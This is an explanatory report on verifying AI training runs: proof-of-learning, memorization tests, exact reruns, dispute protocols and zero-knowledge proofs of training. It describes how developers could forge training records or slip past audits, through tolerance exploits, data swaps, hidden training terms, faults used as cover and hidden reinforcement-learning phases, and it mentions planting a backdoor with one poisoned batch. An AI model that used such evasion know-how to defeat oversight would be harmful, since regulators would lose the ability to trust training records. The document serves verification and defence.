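Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If g is the change in the record and g′ is the change the verifier gets, the interval passes only if

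$$\|g-g'\|<\alpha\,\min(\|g\|,\|g'\|)$$

With α = 1, the difference between the two changes can be no longer than the shorter change, so they must point within 60 degrees of each other. A record with a near-zero learning rate fails because the verifier's rerun produces almost no change, so almost no error is permitted. This check stopped all the attacks known at the time. A regulator could reject near-zero learning rates more simply by leaving them off a list of approved settings, since no useful training method has one.

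Verifiers could drop the tolerance if reruns matched bit for bit. Jia and colleagues tried the settings available in 2021 for making calculations repeatable. These slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and for ResNet-50 they didn't reduce the reproduction error. The tools have since improved enough to allow exact reruns of a language model like OPEN-1B.

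### Why nobody can prove the scheme secure

A security proof would have to show that the verifier has chosen the right tolerance. Fang and colleagues prove that a smallest possible tolerance exists for a given rate of accepting honest steps, but nobody knows how to calculate it because it depends on the noise of particular machines and software. If the verifier checks only some of the intervals, the proof would also have to show that checking those is enough to verify the rest, and nobody knows how to choose a small set for which that is true.

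Even with exact arithmetic and a check of every step, someone who already has the final weights might be able to find another valid sequence of training steps that leads to them, using less computation than training would. Whether this is possible is an open problem in the theory of optimization, so Fang and colleagues could prove neither that the scheme is secure nor that such a forgery exists. Their experiments are mildly encouraging. Two ResNet-20 runs that differed only in their random choices ended with weights farther apart than the length of the weight vector itself, and no available training example moved a new model's weights toward those of a finished one.

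A rough count using OPEN-1B's figures shows why the problem is hard. A batch of 4.7 million tokens contains about 80 million bits, while the model's 1.61 billion weights, at 16 bits each, contain about 26 billion. A batch can therefore produce only a minute fraction of the possible updates, so a forger who has to match every bit can't reach weights of their choice in one step. But the 80,957 batches of the whole run contain about 250 times as many bits as the weights do. The count therefore doesn't rule out a different dataset that leads to exactly the same model, though it doesn't show whether anyone could find one.

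*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both scaling the method up and making it robust against forgers as unsolved.

### Testing what a checkpoint has memorized

Regulators need more than Jia and colleagues set out to provide. Their proof-of-learning counts a forgery as successful only if it takes less computation than honest training, but a developer with something to hide might be willing to use more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud aimed to detect any computationally feasible forgery and to confirm which data the developer used. They look for tests that take little enough computation to run on every training interval, so that only suspicious intervals need to be rerun.

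Their main test uses a short-lived kind of memorization. Just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and then the advantage fades. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out text}-\text{loss on }d$$

In an honest record, M is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M peaked at the expected checkpoint. They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models, and it was clearer in the version with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The verifier only has to compute predictions for about 1 percent of the data, and the new tests require 1.3 percent as much computation as the original run.

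Fake checkpoints made by interpolating between two real ones don't have these peaks, so that forgery fails. A record spliced from two training runs also fails, because checkpoints after the splice show no memorization of the passages listed before it.

The method can also estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped. For each passage, the verifier measures how much M rose over the interval. It then takes the value below which a tenth of the held-out passages fall, and counts how many of the declared training passages fall below it as well:

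$$\lambda=\frac{\text{share of declared passages below the cutoff}}{\text{share of held-out passages below the cutoff}}$$

If 6 percent of the declared passages are below the cutoff, compared with 10 percent of the held-out ones, the developer skipped at most 60 percent of the interval's data. If only 0.5 percent of the declared passages are below it, the developer skipped at most 5 percent. In simulations with GPT-2, the bound was tight enough to distinguish an honest interval from one in which the developer had skipped a small part of the data. Because it is only an upper bound, a high value is a reason to rerun the interval, not proof of cheating.

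Undeclared extra data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test whether a model remembers text it doesn't have. The verifier can only notice that the weights moved too far. Adding 50 percent more web text to one interval caused a visible spike, and so did adding only 5 percent of programming code. Smaller additions in a few intervals would go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues suspect that a developer could hide larger ones by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports. Liu and Sharma similarly criticize statistical tests in general because evidence that a model memorized the declared data doesn't rule out training on other data.

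To prevent forgers from tailoring data to weights, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in the dataset changes both, so a forger can't design a batch for a particular point in training. But the dataset has to exist before training begins, so Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

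To calculate the losses, the verifier has to run each checkpoint in the declared architecture. Checkpoints from a looped model would probably predict badly without the loop, so normal losses and well-placed peaks are some evidence that the declared architecture is right. They are weaker evidence about the optimizer and other settings, which Choi and colleagues leave outside their definition of the problem.

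### Reconstructing and swapping data

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require the training data. The verifier searches for artificial data that would make the declared procedure produce the same changes to the model's weights as a stretch of the record. It then trains new models on the artificial data and tests them on real examples. The new models should do fairly well if the record is honest, because the artificial data should resemble the real data. They should learn little if the record is forged, because no such data produced the changes. In experiments on standard models and datasets, the test identified the true owner against a range of forgeries, including those that had defeated earlier schemes.

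Chang and colleagues' method compares rival claims and accepts the one whose training record yields the most accurate new models. A regulator has only one record, so it would need a pass mark, which the method doesn't provide. The method also assumes that a forger wants to spend less than honest training would cost.

Their classification of forgeries is still useful to regulators. In one type, the training program contains a hidden term that steers the model toward the stolen weights, so training ends at those weights whatever data is used. They assume that the verifier can run the program but can't easily inspect it. A regulator that insists on a readable training specification, in a restricted format, would see the hidden term.

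In a more modest forgery, the developer keeps the checkpoints but replaces an example it shouldn't have used with another that produces almost the same update. It can then deny having trained on the original. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors from such swaps with the rounding errors of honest reruns. Swaps were easiest for examples the model already predicted well, because these hardly affect the update. The paper found no good replacements for examples with a high loss. The developer also has to succeed every time the example appears in training. Swaps came closest to passing in the low-precision bfloat format when only about one example in a hundred was replaced. Their errors were then the same size as the rounding errors of honest reruns or about ten times larger. A tight tolerance should therefore catch many swaps, though it might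 miss a few well-chosen ones. Exact reruns would remove the rounding error that can conceal them.

### What it would cost to store the record

Frequent checkpoints make forgery harder, but frontier models are large. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. To rerun a step, the verifier also needs the optimizer's two running averages per weight. If the developer stores these at 32 bits each, they add 3,240 gigabytes, so one complete checkpoint is about 4 terabytes. Over a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's, the totals would be:

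| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimizer averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81 | 0.07 petabytes | 0.33 petabytes |
| 100 | 810 | 0.66 petabytes | 3.3 petabytes |
| 10 | 8,096 | 6.6 petabytes | 33 petabytes |
| 1 | 80,957 | 66 petabytes | 328 petabytes |

Storing 3.3 petabytes at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $66,000 a month, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier run. Saving every step would cost $6.6 million a month. It would also be hard to do, because if a step takes 30 seconds, as OPEN-1B's did, the developer would have to write 135 gigabytes a second for the entire run. Saving every 10 steps, which was enough to defeat Zhang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100, would be expensive but feasible. If reruns were exact, rounding errors would not build up between checkpoints, so the developer could save less often, but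 each check would take longer.

Liu and Sharma reduce the storage by having a program on the developer's machines fingerprint every step and replay a random few during the run, while the weights are still in memory. To make a fingerprint, the program multiplies the weight matrices by fixed, much narrower ones. Any change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter a great many weights, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory. But the practical version relies on scrambled code that the developer supposedly can't forge, alter or extract. That assumption may be good enough for ranking research models, which is what Liu and Sharma built the method for, but it is a strong one to make about a state that controls the machines. *OVIG* (2026), which works with gradient signals,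 and *SciCheck* (2026) also propose ways to verify the integrity of training.

### When the developer is the forger

A developer with a forbidden model has several advantages over a thief in forging a training record. It knows the real data order, has all the real checkpoints, and can choose the data with the forgery in mind. It may also be willing to use as much compute on the forgery as it did on training. Jia and colleagues don't count such a forgery as dishonest, so their guarantee doesn't cover it.

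The verifier also has advantages over a court, which sees the record only after the theft. A regulator can fix the seeds, the checkpoint interval and the permitted settings before training starts, and demand a commitment to each checkpoint as the run proceeds. Snapshots of the weights saved by the chips could then link the committed checkpoints to actual training. Committing to checkpoints during the run would also block most of the forgeries above, because they start from the finished weights.

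How much this helps depends on what the developer misreports. If the developer misreports the architecture, the forgery with a near-zero learning rate would pass under a fixed tolerance for any declared architecture with weights of the right shape, because it involves no training. The original scheme therefore provides no evidence about architecture when the developer is a determined forger. With the improved tolerance or exact reruns, the developer would need a real training path for the declared design, and the final model would have to work when run as declared.

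A developer could produce a genuine training record by training a permitted model to imitate a forbidden one. The record could truthfully show a permitted architecture, a permitted update rule and training data written by an undeclared model, so no check of the record would find anything wrong. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their proof can't link a model to a copy trained to imitate it. To catch this, a verifier would have to investigate where the data came from and what else the developer's chips were doing.

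Suppose instead that the developer declares the architecture truthfully but hides a short phase of training, such as reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. That phase may be the entire violation of a rule on training methods, though it hardly matters in an ownership dispute because it doesn't change who owns the model. The training record is also weakest as evidence here, because Choi and colleagues can't detect small changes to the weights, and memorization becomes fainter toward the end of training as the learning rate falls.

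A verifier could rerun a far larger share of the post-training than of the pre-training. For reinforcement learning, the log would have to include the model's attempts and the reward for each. Recomputing the updates from that log would show only that the developer applied the rewards as recorded, so the verifier would also have to regenerate some of the attempts from the logged weights and run the declared reward program on them to see whether it gives the same scores.

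## Can rerunning parts of the training expose a false record?

The forged training records described so far passed because the verifier had to tolerate rounding errors. If an honest rerun always gave exactly the same weights, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. A forger who reached a stolen model's weights in 125 small jumps would then fail at the first jump anyone checked, since a single wrong bit changes the hash.

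Exact reruns also make the record smaller. The verifier compares 32-byte hashes instead of terabytes of weights, and the hashes for all 80,957 steps of a run like OPEN-1B's would fit in 2.6 megabytes. The developer still has to keep some full checkpoints, but it can regenerate the ones in between on request, and the verifier can check those against the hashes.

On a single type of chip, much of the computation can be reproduced exactly without extra work. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one AI chip and got identical bits every time. Exact reproduction becomes harder when the verifier's chips differ from the developer's.

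### Copying the developer's rounding

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), consider a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects it of secretly adding bad data. Their scheme is "optimistic" because nobody checks the training until someone complains. An auditor then repeats the training and compares the results. But when they trained the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, seed and data order, they got three different models, with accuracies of 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 percent.

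Their remedy is to calculate each layer with 64-bit numbers and round the results to 32 bits. The chips disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference, but not always. Suppose both parties round to two decimals, and the trainer's chip gets 2.34499 where the auditor's gets 2.34501. The trainer rounds to 2.34 and the auditor to 2.35, and the two runs drift apart from then on.

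The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded when a value is almost halfway between two rounded values, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer marks all other values "ignore", because copying those directions would cause new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 2.34001 and the auditor gets 2.33999, both should round to 2.34, but an auditor who copied "down" would get 2.33.

With this log, the auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly for every pairing of the three chips. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged entries per step, out of roughly 92 million for the language model GPT-2 and 456 million for ResNet-50. Nobody can yet predict which entries will be needed, so the trainer has to store them all. In a test on GPT-2 with only 512 tokens per step, the compressed entries took about 20 megabytes per step, or some 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run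 on 400 billion tokens, like OPEN-1B's, would produce about 16 petabytes of rounding logs, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

A dishonest trainer could also choose its roundings to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this would give it little control, but leave a full analysis to future work. Any model it produced this way would still come from the declared data and settings, so choosing the roundings wouldn't help it hide a forbidden architecture.

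### Finding the first disagreement

If the trainer and auditor end with different weights, they can find where their records first differ by comparing the Merkle trees that each keeps of its checkpoints. Starting at the root, they compare the hashes of the two branches below, follow the left branch if its hashes differ and the right one if they don't, and repeat. With OPEN-1B's 810 checkpoints, ten comparisons would find two neighboring checkpoints where the parties agree on the first and disagree on the second. A judge then reruns only that interval to determine who is wrong. An auditor who made a false accusation would lose the dispute at this point, and a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

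Even one interval of a frontier run may still be too much for a judge to rerun. Gensyn, which later trained OPEN-1B, designed a scheme called *Verde* that narrows the dispute to one operation (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and a referee with very little computing power can identify the right result as long as at least one of them is honest.

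The trainers first send the referee hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints each. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and both trainers rerun the twentieth of the training that led up to it, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single step. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or about 5 percent of the training. With 100 checkpoints per round, they would add up to about 1 percent but require more storage.

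Each trainer then lists every operation in the disputed step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. At the first entry where the lists differ, there are three possibilities:

- The operation or its connections differ. The referee looks at the specified model to see which trainer has it right.
- The inputs differ. The referee checks them against hashes that both trainers have already accepted.
- Only the outputs differ. The referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

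Rerunning parts of the training works well for checking an architecture. Suppose a developer secretly ran the model's layers twice. If it listed the extra operations, the referee would see them. If it left them out, some listed output would not follow from its inputs.

Arun and colleagues avoid rounding logs by making every chip add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so a chip can work on many entries at once as long as it adds the terms within each entry in sequence. Adding in sequence wastes some of the chip's capacity, especially on small models.

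| Scheme | Model and task | Nvidia chips | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 (23 million weights), training; GPT-2 (117 million), fine-tuning | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | DistilBERT (66 million), training | T4; A100 | 258%; 312% |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama (1 billion), training | T4; A100 | 374%; 67% |
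| Arun and colleagues | Llama (8 billion), fine-tuning a small add-on | A100 | 126% |

The Verde tests used 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, while frontier developers train with fewer bits per number on thousands of chips. Gensyn has since trained OPEN-1B reproducibly on 48 chips, so reproducible training isn't limited to one chip.

Neither scheme reduces the work needed to detect a lie. An honest party still has to repeat the entire run, which hardly anyone could afford for a frontier model. The developer would also have to share its data and the weights of any private model it started from. A regulator would more likely rerun a sample of steps and use the dispute procedure if one doesn't match.

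### What exact training costs now

Frontier developers have started making their training exactly repeatable for their own reasons, with much less overhead than these early tests suggest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead", without giving a percentage. Much of the work went into making gradient calculations repeatable. Normally, many processors on a chip add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gave each processor its own space and added up the results in a fixed order afterward. The developers mainly wanted to be able to debug a run by replaying it, for example to find out why the loss suddenly jumped.

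Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) reports that making the training program and the text-generating program agree exactly slowed the system behind a model with 276 billion weights by less than 5 percent. For a while, the exact version was faster because the communication code written for it happened to be quicker. The figure doesn't directly measure how much making a months-long training run replayable would slow it.

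*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports the slowdown for training itself, measured on a Llama model with 7 billion weights using eight H100 chips. Exact training took 1.6 percent longer with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192. Computing the gradients for attention took the largest share of the extra time. These slowdowns would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

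These measurements didn't cover splitting individual layers across chips, which frontier runs often also do. The chips must then add up their partial results at every layer, and the two communication settings that fix the order of addition cut bandwidth by 64 and 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even the faster setting could make each step take 6 to 10 percent longer, though they suspect that much of the delay would overlap with other work. They propose writing special communication code to avoid the delay.

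Rerunning reinforcement learning exactly requires reproducing the generated text as well as the updates. A server normally processes many requests together, and the rounding for one request can depend on how many others share the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that removing this dependence slowed generation by 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent in Thinking Machines Lab's first version. A later figure of under 5 percent suggests that better engineering can remove most of this slowdown.

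Exact training may even benefit developers. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.7 billion weights. When the numbers in training and generation matched exactly, the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward. Many developers would probably want exact training even if no regulator required it.

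### Staying exact through every update

Cost may be a smaller obstacle than keeping the run reproducible as its software changes. A training run depends on drivers, compilers, communication libraries and thousands of lines of chip code, and engineers update all of these during the run. Any update could change the order in which numbers are added. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, promises the same trajectory from the same seed only if the settings, hardware and software are also unchanged. Getting two different programs to match is harder still, and vLLM (2025) had to check every call to every piece of chip code to do it.

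The verifier can rerun each segment of training with the software that originally produced it, so the new software doesn't have to match the old. The developer only needs to record when each update took effect and keep a copy of the earlier version. A run with 50 updates would have 51 segments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a training specification that would fix the type of chip, the order of addition and the versions of key components.

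Rerunning parts of the training seems to be a good way to expose a false record if the verifier checks promptly, while the old software still runs and the same chips are available. It is less effective if questions arise years later. An update might also make training nondeterministic without anyone noticing. Nobody could then reproduce that stretch of training, and it would look just like a cover-up. Developers could limit the damage by replaying a few of their own training steps every day.

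Hardware faults would cause some mismatches even with perfect software. About once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If the run had a million steps, a verifier who checked 1,000 of them would find, on average, at most one mismatch caused by these errors.

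A single mismatch therefore doesn't prove cheating. Tracing the mismatch to one operation should help, because a fault would typically produce a wrong output from correct inputs, while a step trained on undeclared data would differ from the declared step at the first input. But a developer could try to disguise small alterations as faults, and telling the two apart statistically is still an open problem.

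### A thousand checks of a million steps

Suppose a verifier reruns 1,000 randomly chosen steps of a million-step run, and every altered step it checks fails to match. The usual sampling formula gives these chances of catching the developer:

| Altered steps | Share of the run | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
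| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A false architecture would fail the first check, and large amounts of undeclared data are almost as easy to find. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, half the steps in its record would use examples missing from the declared dataset, and seven checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding such a step. If the developer used only 10 percent more data than it declared, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that it would take 49 checks to reach the same chance.

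The thousand reruns would take 0.1 percent as much computing as the training, provided the weights from before each sampled step are available. Saving the weights at every step is impractical for a large model. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the verifier has to recompute about 50 steps on average to reach and check each step it selected, which raises the computing needed to about 5 percent of that used in training. It can compare the hashes of the extra steps too, so its chance of finding a single altered step also rises to about 5 percent.

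### How much can one step change?

If the verifier relies only on random checks, a developer could hide an entire forbidden training run with one false step. The developer could train a model in secret and swap in its weights partway through the declared run, and 1,000 random checks would miss the swap 99.9 percent of the time.

Checking the largest updates, as in the original proof-of-learning scheme, would expose a jump that large. Some modern optimizers make outliers especially obvious. Muon, which *DeepSeek-V4* uses for most of the model, rescales each update to a standard size before applying the learning rate. A developer limited to normal-sized updates would need many false steps to turn one model into another. If it needed 1,000, the random checks would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and if it needed 10,000, they would almost certainly catch one.

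An altered step of normal size is harder to assess. A cheater might use one to plant a backdoor with a single batch of poisoned examples. Nobody seems to have measured how much one altered batch could do to a frontier model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave open how small a deviation a cheater could still exploit.

An alteration near the end of training is probably more dangerous than one near the start, because less training follows that could undo it, so it would make sense to check the final steps more heavily. Rerunning the last 1,000 steps in full would take only another 0.1 percent of the training compute.

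### Whose machine does the rerun?

The verifier learns more if it reruns steps on its own hardware, because it then controls exactly which program runs and can inspect the architecture, the update rule and the data. This doesn't require a huge machine. A replay server with 1 percent of the developer's computing power, running a tenth as efficiently because the code was written for other chips, could still recheck 0.1 percent of the steps, or 1,000 in a million.

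But the server would hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could keep covert leaks from such a server down to kilobits per second, for less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take 250 years, but a 20-kilobyte description of the architecture and training method would take under three minutes. Isolation therefore protects the weights far better than the design, which is what the verifier wants to check. A company might accept that risk with a domestic regulator bound by confidentiality rules, but a government would be much less likely to accept it with a rival.

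If the developer reruns the steps on its own hardware, the secrets can stay there. The verifier sees only hashes of the inputs and outputs, ideally matched against traffic that network taps recorded during the original run. It can confirm that some program turns the committed inputs into the committed outputs, and perhaps how much data and computing that took, but it can't see which program. If the size of each workload is limited, this method might be enough to show that chips were serving users instead of training, but it can't distinguish a permitted architecture from a forbidden one that uses the same amounts of data and computing.

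The verifier also needs some assurance that the developer's machine calculated the answer and didn't look it up. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer rerun each challenged step itself and attach a cryptographic proof that the step followed the committed training specification. The verifier never sees the specification.

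## Can a cryptographic proof confirm a design without revealing it?

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes hashes of its data and model, then proves that the declared procedure, run on that data, produced that model. For one training step, the developer proves that it knows weights θ, optimizer averages s and a batch d for which

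$$H(\theta,s)=h_i,\qquad H(d)=c_i,\qquad H(F(\theta,s,d))=h_{i+1}$$

Here H is a hash function and F is the training step. The verifier sees only the hashes of the model before the step, the model after it, and the batch. It checks a short file instead of rerunning the step, and a developer without matching weights and data has practically no chance of producing a file that passes.

The statement hides the weights and the data but not F, which includes the architecture and the update rule. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the training process, because the public program that verifies the proof encodes that process. Companies would probably object, since the process is often a trade secret.

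### Why these proofs have been so expensive

A proof system turns a training step into equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12. Each multiplication and intermediate result adds equations. The system then tests all the equations together at random points, which would almost certainly expose even a single false value.

Random tests can be very cheap when the arithmetic is exact. To check a claimed matrix product C = AB, for example, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

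$$A(Br)=Cr$$

For square matrices with 16,384 rows, this takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion, and a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. But AI chips round their results, so the two sides usually differ slightly even when C is exactly what the chip produced. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers (whole numbers with a common scale) and prove that version. This may be good enough for checking a chatbot's answer, but it works less well for training, where small differences grow from step to step and the proven run would soon differ from the real one.

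Proving the rounding as well has been far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimated that proving the floating-point calculation for one token in one of the 48 blocks of Qwen-14B, a language model, would take 33.87 hours. The fixed-point version took 95 seconds. Proving all 48 blocks in floating point would take about 67 days, and that covers only a prediction, not the training.

Training adds gradients and updates, which greatly increase the number of values to prove. It is also stateful and often randomized, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, so a proof has to carry the optimizer's averages from one step to the next and account for every random draw. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen, a later system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural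 Networks* (2024), doesn't require the developer to fix the number of training steps in advance. It took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a small image-recognition network.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof of training costs roughly 500,000 times as much as the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, and proving a randomly chosen thousandth of the run would still cost $50 billion.

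### Proofs of fine-tuning

Developers can already prove small amounts of fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training changes only a small set of added weights, so there is less to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the prediction, the gradients and the update in such a step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured how long it took on one Nvidia A100 chip:

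| Weights in the model | Tokens | Time to prove one step | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 seconds | 47 seconds |

Xia and colleagues calculated that, for the 7-billion-weight model and 2,048 tokens, proving the step took about 11,000 times as long as running it. VeriLoRA had reported a factor of about 1,000. The lower figure seems more plausible, because the chip would need roughly 0.2 seconds for the ordinary step even at its peak speed. Both figures are well below 500,000, but they are for fixed-point arithmetic and an unusually light kind of training. Memory is also a constraint, since this model's proof allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer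 at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of individual LoRA steps into one certificate for the whole run. It shows that a model came from a public starting point, under a declared program, using data the developer had committed to. It can also enforce quotas on each source of data. Proving a step took 17 to 31 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours. The final certificate is 4 to 6 megabytes, and checking it takes less than a fifth of a second. These times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as unreported.

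A regulator could use such a certificate to confirm that a company had added only a permitted kind of fine-tuning to an approved model. The certificate would not show how the approved model was built, and frontier post-training often changes all the weights.

### A blueprint for whole training runs

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is an attempt to prove pre-training at frontier scale, using the chips' real floating-point arithmetic and keeping the architecture secret. It avoids most of the work of a full proof by covering only a small part of the training. The verifier samples some of the training steps and some of the numbers within each sampled step. The developer's chips do the calculations outside the proof, which only has to confirm the sampled results.

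**Before the run.** The developer writes a private training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. This lists the operations in each layer with their sizes, the matching gradient calculations, the optimizer, and how the dataset and a seed determine each batch. It also fixes the number formats, the order of addition and the way chips exchange results. The developer then publishes a single commitment:

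$$h=H\big(H(\text{specification})\,\|\,\text{root}(\text{data})\,\|\,\text{root}(\theta_0)\,\|\,H(\text{claims})\big)$$

The bars join strings, the roots are Merkle tree roots, and θ₀ stands for the starting weights. The claims are promises about the run, such as a maximum number of operations, and their limits are public.

A public checking program reads the specification as a secret input. Because the same program works for every model, publishing it reveals nothing about any particular design. The verifier can still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size from the other records.

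In the first step, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that the step followed the specification. The developer couldn't have prepared the result in advance, because it didn't know which examples the verifier would pick. This ties the commitment to real computation. To show that the starting weights didn't come from an earlier, undeclared run, the developer would also have to prove that it generated them from a declared seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the details of that proof to later work.

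During the run, the developer's chips hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output, and link the hashes into a chain. Network devices separately fingerprint the traffic between servers. Without that outside record, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The devices can't record traffic between chips inside the same server.

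Before training starts, the verifier commits to a secret random seed, which it reveals only after signing the end of the hash chain, when the developer can no longer change the record. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check. For each selected step, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the calculation on its own chips and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The program running there checks that each sampled number and its inputs match the committed hashes, then recalculates the number using the chip's rounding. If the number was also sent between servers, the program compares it with the network record.

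In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a typical matrix product has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million. Each entry is a sum of 16,384 products, and proving one product with its rounding takes about 90 equations. Proving the whole matrix would take 49 trillion equations, while proving 4,605 sampled entries takes 6.8 billion. The estimated costs on 1,024 chips are:

| What the developer proves | Time | Cost |
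|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| One full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

Checking 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 six-layer stretches and ten full steps would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the cost of a $100 million run. The cost is low only because the verifier checks so little of the run. If the run had 100,000 steps, each step would cost $1,000, and even a sampled proof of one would cost 14 times that. The estimates also assume that the model processes 2,048 tokens at a time. A full batch contains millions, so a verifier would have to pay more or sample within the batch as well.

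This should be enough to expose a false architecture. If a developer secretly ran more layers than its specification declared, the input to the model's final stage would not match the output of the last declared layer, and the gradients would be wrong too. The extra layers could also add traffic between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a single challenge to catch any of these differences.

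### What 4,605 samples can miss

The sampling formula for training steps also works for the entries of a matrix. If 1 percent of the entries are false, the chance that 4,605 random samples miss all of them is

$$(1-0.01)^{4605}=e^{4605\,\ln 0.99}\approx e^{-46.3}\approx 8\times10^{-21}$$

which is just under 10⁻²⁰. The number 4,605 comes from dividing the natural logarithm of 10²⁰, about 46.05, by 0.01. With the same number of samples, smaller deviations in the 34-million-entry matrix are much easier to hide:

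| Share of entries altered | Number of entries | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 3,360 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 336 | 95% |

The verifier would need 46,052 samples, and about ten times as much work, to reduce the chance of missing a 0.1 percent deviation to 10⁻²⁰. If the developer alters one number and calculates everything after it correctly, only the altered number fails the check, so the verifier has to sample that number to detect the change.

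A different architecture would change nearly every entry, so these gaps matter mainly if a developer could influence what a model learns by altering a few hundred numbers at the right moments. Whether that is possible is still an open question.

The 10⁻²⁰ figure also applies only to one matrix in a step that the verifier has already selected. If 1 percent of a run's steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps would almost certainly include one, as with reruns, but proving all 1,000 in full would cost $14 million. The $326,000 budget covers ten full proofs, which would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a false step. The cheaper checks compensate for this low chance if the deviation affects every layer, but not if it affects a few operations in a few steps.

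### How close the blueprint is to working

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's training costs would rise by 2 to 10 percent. Most of the increase comes from making training exactly repeatable, an overhead they measured on a small model. The rest comes from hashing. An early version added 1.6 to 3.3 percent, and they expect a better one to add 0.5 to 1.5 percent. They haven't yet measured the speed of the proofs, and they warn that the speed they assumed may be optimistic.

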